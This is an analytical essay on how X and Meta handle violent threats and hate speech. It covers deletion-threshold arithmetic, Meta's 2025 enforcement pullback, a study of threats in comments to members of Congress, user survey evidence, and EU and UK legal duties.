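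X relies more than the other platforms on limiting how many people see a post. In 2023 it adopted a policy called "Freedom of Speech, not Freedom of Reach", which makes some posts "less discoverable" (Axios, *Watchdog accuses X again of not moderating hate speech*, 2023). X first applied it to posts that might break its hateful conduct rule. This is a sensible compromise for much non-violent hate speech, because the opinion stays up but X stops recommending it to strangers. It works badly for threats and calls to kill, because a threat frightens its target even if nobody else sees it, and a call to kill can lead to violence even if only one reader acts on it.

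X doesn't always use the milder penalty of restricting a post's visibility either. CyberWell, a group that monitors online antisemitism, reported posts containing an Arabic slur against Jews to several platforms. TikTok removed 80% of them and Meta 59%, according to JNS's *X removed none of reported posts using anti-Jewish Arabic slur*. X removed none and restricted the visibility of only 15%.

### Why threats get a lower threshold

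A platform that wants to do as little damage as possible has to weigh two mistakes, deleting a harmless post and leaving up a harmful one. Suppose that wrongly deleting a post does 4 units of damage, leaving up an insult does 1 and leaving up a threat does 36. These numbers are invented. If p is the probability that a post breaks the rule, deleting it does less damage on average when

p > F / (F + M)

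where F is the damage from a false alarm and M is the damage from a miss. For threats, the threshold is 4 / (4 + 36), or 10%. For insults it is 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%.

Few platforms would want to delete posts that are 90% likely to be harmless, so they send doubtful posts to human reviewers. Suppose a review always gets the right answer and counts as a loss of 0.5 units, but a harmful post does a tenth of its damage while it waits. If p is the probability that a post is harmful and M is the damage a harmful post does if left up, the expected loss from review is 0.5 + 0.1 × p × M. The platform should leave the post up, delete it or send it to review, depending on which has the lowest expected loss.

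| Probability that the post breaks the rule | Threats | Insults |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it up | Below 1.5% | Below 56% |
| Send it to a reviewer | 1.5% to 46% | 56% to 85% |
| Delete it at once | Above 46% | Above 85% |

The two kinds differ mostly in how many posts people read. Near the bottom of the review range for threats, reviewers would read about 65 posts for each real threat. If they could read every post instantly, the threshold for automatic deletion would be 87.5% for both kinds, because a wrongful deletion does the same damage under both rules. The threshold for threats is lower only because they can do harm while they wait for review.

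The calculation requires scores that are accurate probabilities, which many classifiers don't provide. Somebody also has to decide that a missed threat is 36 times as bad as a missed insult. A platform concerned mostly with advertisers might choose a much smaller ratio, since an advertiser may not want to appear beside either.

### Facebook's "worst of the worst"

Facebook's software found 95% of the hate speech the company removed in the second quarter of 2020 before any user reported it, according to AdExchanger. The figure was 24% when Facebook began publishing it a few years earlier. This proactive rate is a share of what Facebook removed, so it leaves out hate speech that both software and users missed, and it gives mild insults the same weight as calls to kill.

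Facebook's rules protected every race and both sexes equally, and its classifiers deleted contempt for men or white people as readily as contempt for minorities. In December 2020 The Washington Post reported, from internal documents, that Facebook was changing this. Engineers on a project called WoW, for "worst of the worst", scored attacks by their estimated harm, then tuned the automatic systems to focus on hateful language about Black people, Muslims, Jews, LGBTQ people and people of more than one race.

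Facebook made posts such as "men are pigs" a low priority. They still broke the written rule, and Facebook would still act on them if somebody complained, but its software no longer deleted them automatically. The Post reported that Facebook was deleting about 10,000 fewer posts a day as a result.

The project ranked posts largely by which group they attacked, so it did not separate violent from non-violent hate speech. A contemptuous post about a minority could get more attention than an equally contemptuous one about men, even though neither mentioned violence. There is a good case for that if the minority is much more likely to face attacks offline. But users could not have learned from the published rule that Facebook enforced it unevenly.

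### The January 2025 decision

Meta's decision of January 2025 also left some violations for users to report, but on a far larger scale. It came on the same day as the new wording of the hate speech rule. Zuckerberg said Meta would focus its filters on illegal and high-severity violations and wait for a report before acting on lesser ones. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* quotes him as saying the filters would also need "much higher confidence" before taking a post down.

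In the calculation above, requiring higher confidence before deleting a post amounts to giving more weight to false alarms. If wrongly deleting a post does 8 units of damage instead of 4, the simple threshold rises from 10% to 18% for threats and from 80% to 89% for insults. Raising the threshold is more harmful for threats, because each additional missed threat does more damage than a missed insult.

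Meta treated hateful conduct as a less severe violation. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* lists terrorism, child exploitation and fraud among Meta's examples of serious violations, but not hate speech.

Threats are harder to place. Meta's rules classify a threat that could lead to death as "high-severity", which suggests that the filters should still scan for it, but threats were also missing from the examples. In *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate listed violence and incitement beside hate speech among the areas where Meta might stop enforcing its rules proactively. The center reported in a 2026 study that Meta had scaled back proactive enforcement for threats, hateful conduct and bullying, according to Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen After Meta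 Cuts Back*.

Meta most likely kept looking for the gravest threats but cut back on looking for others, without saying where the boundary was. It was also still scanning for hateful conduct in the spring of 2025, since its classifiers flagged both monkey emoji posts. But it had changed how readily it acted on what they found.

Some free-speech advocates and critics of hate speech agreed on parts of this. The digital rights group EFF condemned the new permissions for anti-LGBTQ speech, but wrote that less automated flagging and more staff for appeals would in theory be good for expression. These positions are compatible, because a platform can keep a strict rule and enforce it cautiously.

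### Can users take over?

Relying on user reports works only if people make them and platforms act on them, and the evidence that platforms act is discouraging. In a 2026 study of antisemitic posts, described in The Jerusalem Post's *Antisemitic social media content often stays online despite users flagging*, platforms removed about 19% of the posts that users had formally flagged and 18% of the others. Flagged posts may have differed from unflagged ones in ways that hide some of the effect of flagging, but that effect can hardly have been large.

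The Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, reported 103 posts and 150 accounts to Instagram in January and February 2026. Instagram removed 7% of them, according to Israel National News. Campaign groups choose what to report in such tests, and the platform may allow posts they consider hateful. Even so, such a low rate suggests that reporting is a poor substitute for detection.

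Plain threats also stay up on X. *X’s Enforcement Gaps on Dehumanization and Threats of Violence Against Muslims* (2026), from the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, examines 464 posts made by US accounts between January and September 2026. Of these, 160 called for burning mosques, 110 called for killing Muslims and 194 compared Muslims to vermin, parasites or disease. None used coded language, and the researchers found them all by typing obvious phrases into X's search box.

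The search could return only posts that were still up, so it doesn't show what share of such posts X catches. But the posts it found weren't technically difficult to detect. Perspective caught every direct threat in a 2020 test, so a platform with people to check flagged posts could have found ones like these. User reports are also an uncertain remedy here. *Anti-Muslim Hate and Incitement Surges Online in Wake of the US-Israel War* describes an earlier check by the same group, in which X removed 11 of 30 posts that the researchers reported.

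### Meta's own figures

Meta mainly measures its enforcement by prevalence, the share of content views that go to posts breaking a rule. The more views such a post gets, the more it adds to prevalence. On Facebook, the prevalence of hate speech fell from about 0.10% in late 2020 to about 0.02%, or two views in every 10,000, in 2022 and 2023.

According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), prevalence stayed about level in the first half of 2026 in most areas except nudity and violent or graphic content. Neither Hateful Conduct nor Violence and Incitement changed enough for Meta to mention. The rise in graphic content, from about 0.15% to 0.20% of Facebook views, concerns disturbing images, not threats.

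Removals fell much more. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Facebook acted on 3.4 million items under the hateful conduct rule in the first quarter of 2025, its lowest figure since 2018. The number a year earlier was 7.4 million, according to EMARKETER, which says both figures also cover Instagram. The shorter list of banned insults must explain some of the drop. Removals for violence and incitement had begun to fall before the decision, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributes that to updates meant to make detection more accurate.

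Meta's proactive removals fell by about half, from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after, according to a Center for Countering Digital Hate analysis of Meta's figures reported in Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. These totals appear to combine threats, hateful conduct and bullying. User reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million. If the user-report figures count posts that Meta removed after a report, the combined proactive rate fell from 92% to 83%. The rate would then be high in both periods, although Meta removed little more than half as many posts in the second.

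Meta's strongest claim for the new approach is that it makes fewer mistakes. It said it had halved enforcement errors in the United States by the first quarter of 2025 and cut them by more than 75% by the second. Fewer removals alone could explain the halving, because a platform that removes half as many posts with the same precision also makes half as many mistakes. The 75% cut is better evidence of real improvement. By the middle of 2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one enforcement decision in eleven or twelve was wrong. Those figures combine all of Meta's rules, so users can't tell whether it is more often wrong about threats or about insults.

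### Eight million comments to Congress

The Center for Countering Digital Hate tried to measure the effect of the change from outside. Its June 2026 report, *Safety Off*, covers nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at 100 members of the House of Representatives, 50 from each party. It compares the six months before January 2025 with the six months after.

Two language models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1, sorted the comments, and people checked a sample of the results. WIRED's *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed* reports that the researchers applied Meta's current rules to both periods. Otherwise, the change in the rules' wording could have created a difference by itself.

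Threats and hateful comments both more than quadrupled, but the sample also grew from 2.2 million to 5.6 million comments. The last two columns below correct for that growth.

| | Before | After | Per 10,000 comments, before | Per 10,000 comments, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
| Hateful comments | 6,900 | 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |

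After the change, a comment was about 1.7 times as likely to be a threat and about 1.7 times as likely to be hateful, but no more likely to be bullying. Members of Congress received four times as many threats, and that increase matters to them however many other comments they received. But 1.7 is a much closer measure of how much worse commenters' behaviour or Meta's enforcement became.

Weaker enforcement alone, the simplest explanation for the increase, does not easily account for the flat rate of bullying. Meta reportedly cut proactive enforcement for bullying too, so bullying should also have become more common per comment. Perhaps Meta's software had never caught much of it, or perhaps something else made people angrier in ways that led to threats and slurs in particular.

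Several causes are possible. Meta began recommending more political posts at about the same time, which would have brought lawmakers more comments from strangers who disliked them. Donald Trump also returned to office that month. The study had no control group, but comparing replies to the same lawmakers on another platform could have separated some of these causes. Threats can also surge without a new policy. Christopher's *Midterms highlight rise in hate speech* cites research by the same campaign group, which found that calls for violence against ten candidates rose fivefold on X in the months before the November 2026 midterms. X had relaxed its moderation years earlier.

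The method may also have missed some of the older abuse, because outsiders can count only comments that are still up when they collect them. If the researchers collected both sets at the same time, there had been more time to report and delete the earlier comments, which would make the first period look less abusive than it was.

The reported accuracy of about 79% probably describes a checked sample of flagged comments. It can't apply to all 8 million comments, since that would imply about 1.6 million errors, far more than the number of comments the models flagged. If a fifth of the flagged threats were false alarms in both periods, the actual numbers of threats would be about 1,400 and 6,000, and the ratio would not change. Errors could produce the rise only if accuracy differed between the periods. Sarcasm about a new president could have caused such a difference, but probably not one large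 enough to account for most of the rise.

Most of these threats weren't violent hate speech, because they targeted politicians as politicians and didn't attack a protected group. The study's category also included general wishes for a politician's death, which may not name a killer or a method. The results provide a good deal of evidence about threats to public figures but only a little about threats to [GROUP].

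Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct on its platforms did not increase in 2025, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). Both claims can be true. Prevalence covers everything people look at on Facebook, and comments to 100 politicians are a tiny part of that. It also depends on the rule in force, so the figure does not rise if users post more of something that Meta no longer bans. Because the figure is so small, rounding can also hide a large proportional change. A rise from 0.020% to 0.024% is an increase of a fifth, but both round to 0.02%.

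Meta's reply also concerned hateful conduct, while the study's most alarming finding was about threats. Meta could have answered that finding more directly by reporting how common threats are in comments to politicians. Ynetnews reports that many of the comments quoted in the study disappeared shortly before publication. If Meta deleted them, it presumably agreed that they broke its rules and had not acted until someone pointed them out.

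In *Meta must stop enabling violent threats & abuse*, the campaign group calls on Meta to restore proactive enforcement for threats, hateful conduct and bullying together. Its own figures most strongly support starting with threats. Threats are the rarest of the three categories, so checking them takes the least work, and the rules already forbid nearly all of them.

### What users want removed

Survey experiments suggest that users also distinguish threats from insults, though less sharply than a platform might expect. In *Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media* (2024), Pradel, Zilinsky and colleagues showed invented posts to Americans and asked what the platform should do. Some posts were merely rude, some expressed intolerance of a group, which is close to non-violent hate speech, and some threatened violence.

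The two studies had 5,130 and 3,734 participants. A post's severity and target both affected the answers, but overall demand for moderation was limited, and many participants were content to leave even toxic posts alone. A platform that removes all non-violent hate speech therefore probably removes more than many of its American users would ask it to. However, participants judged single posts in a survey, and people who face such abuse every day might answer differently.

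In *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* (2025), Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues showed 2,622 Germans and Americans more than 20,000 invented posts. The content and severity of a message mattered more to people than its context. Deleting hateful posts was popular, but harsh penalties such as losing a job had little support, even for extreme hate. People seem to want the graded response that most platforms already have in their written rules.

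Support for removing calls to violence is high when people are asked about it in general. In *Content Warning* (2025), a survey by Theocharis and colleagues, about 79% of respondents across ten countries favoured removal, compared with 63% in the United States. This doesn't settle what to do with "death to [GROUP]", because people who agree that incitement should be removed may disagree about what counts as incitement.

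### What the EU and UK require

Platforms have less freedom in Europe, where law decides some of these outcomes. The EU's Digital Services Act requires them to deal with content that is illegal under EU or national law, including some incitement to hatred that doesn't call for violence. The Act doesn't define hate speech itself. Platforms must let users report illegal content and must decide on those reports promptly. They must also give reasons when they restrict a post, including when they only reduce its reach, so X can't hide a European user's post without telling the user why.

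Violence is decisive under Article 18, which requires a hosting company to promptly tell the police or judicial authorities if it suspects a crime involving a threat to somebody's life or safety. A credible plan to attack a [GROUP] temple triggers this duty, but a post calling [GROUP] vermin normally doesn't, even in a country where such a post is a crime.

The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks their services create, and can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide turnover if they don't. Ending automated detection of illegal hate speech could be one such risk. Under a voluntary code revised in January 2025, companies including Meta, X, YouTube and TikTok agreed to review, within 24 hours, at least two-thirds of the hate speech notices they get from designated monitoring groups. This gives these expert groups a faster route than ordinary users have. The code doesn't distinguish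 between threats and other illegal hate speech.

The act also requires platforms to publish error rates for their automated moderation. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives these growing reporting duties as the reason Meta now publishes its own figures twice a year instead of every quarter. As a result, researchers have more kinds of data about Meta but wait longer for some of it.

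In the United Kingdom, the Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, limit how long the most serious kinds stay up and remove illegal posts swiftly once they know about them. The Act's priority offences include threats to kill and stirring up hatred. Under English law, stirring up racial hatred can involve threatening, abusive or insulting words, but for religion or sexual orientation the words must be threatening. A campaign calling people vermin could therefore be illegal if it is about their race but lawful if it is about their religion.

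The act also covers some lawful abuse. Platforms must protect children from content that is abusive about characteristics such as race, religion or disability, and the act provides for tools that let adults filter this content on the largest services. Unlike Article 18, the act places no general duty on platforms to report threats to the police.

Ofcom (2026), the regulator that enforces the act, published a statement in May 2026 on commitments from X about illegal hate and terror content. It said evidence from expert groups suggested that such content persisted on some of the largest sites, and it was particularly concerned because of recent attacks on British Jews, including one at a Manchester synagogue in October 2025. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Its powers cover only illegal content and the act's other specific duties, so X can still decide how widely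 to show adults a lawful post calling a religious group rats.
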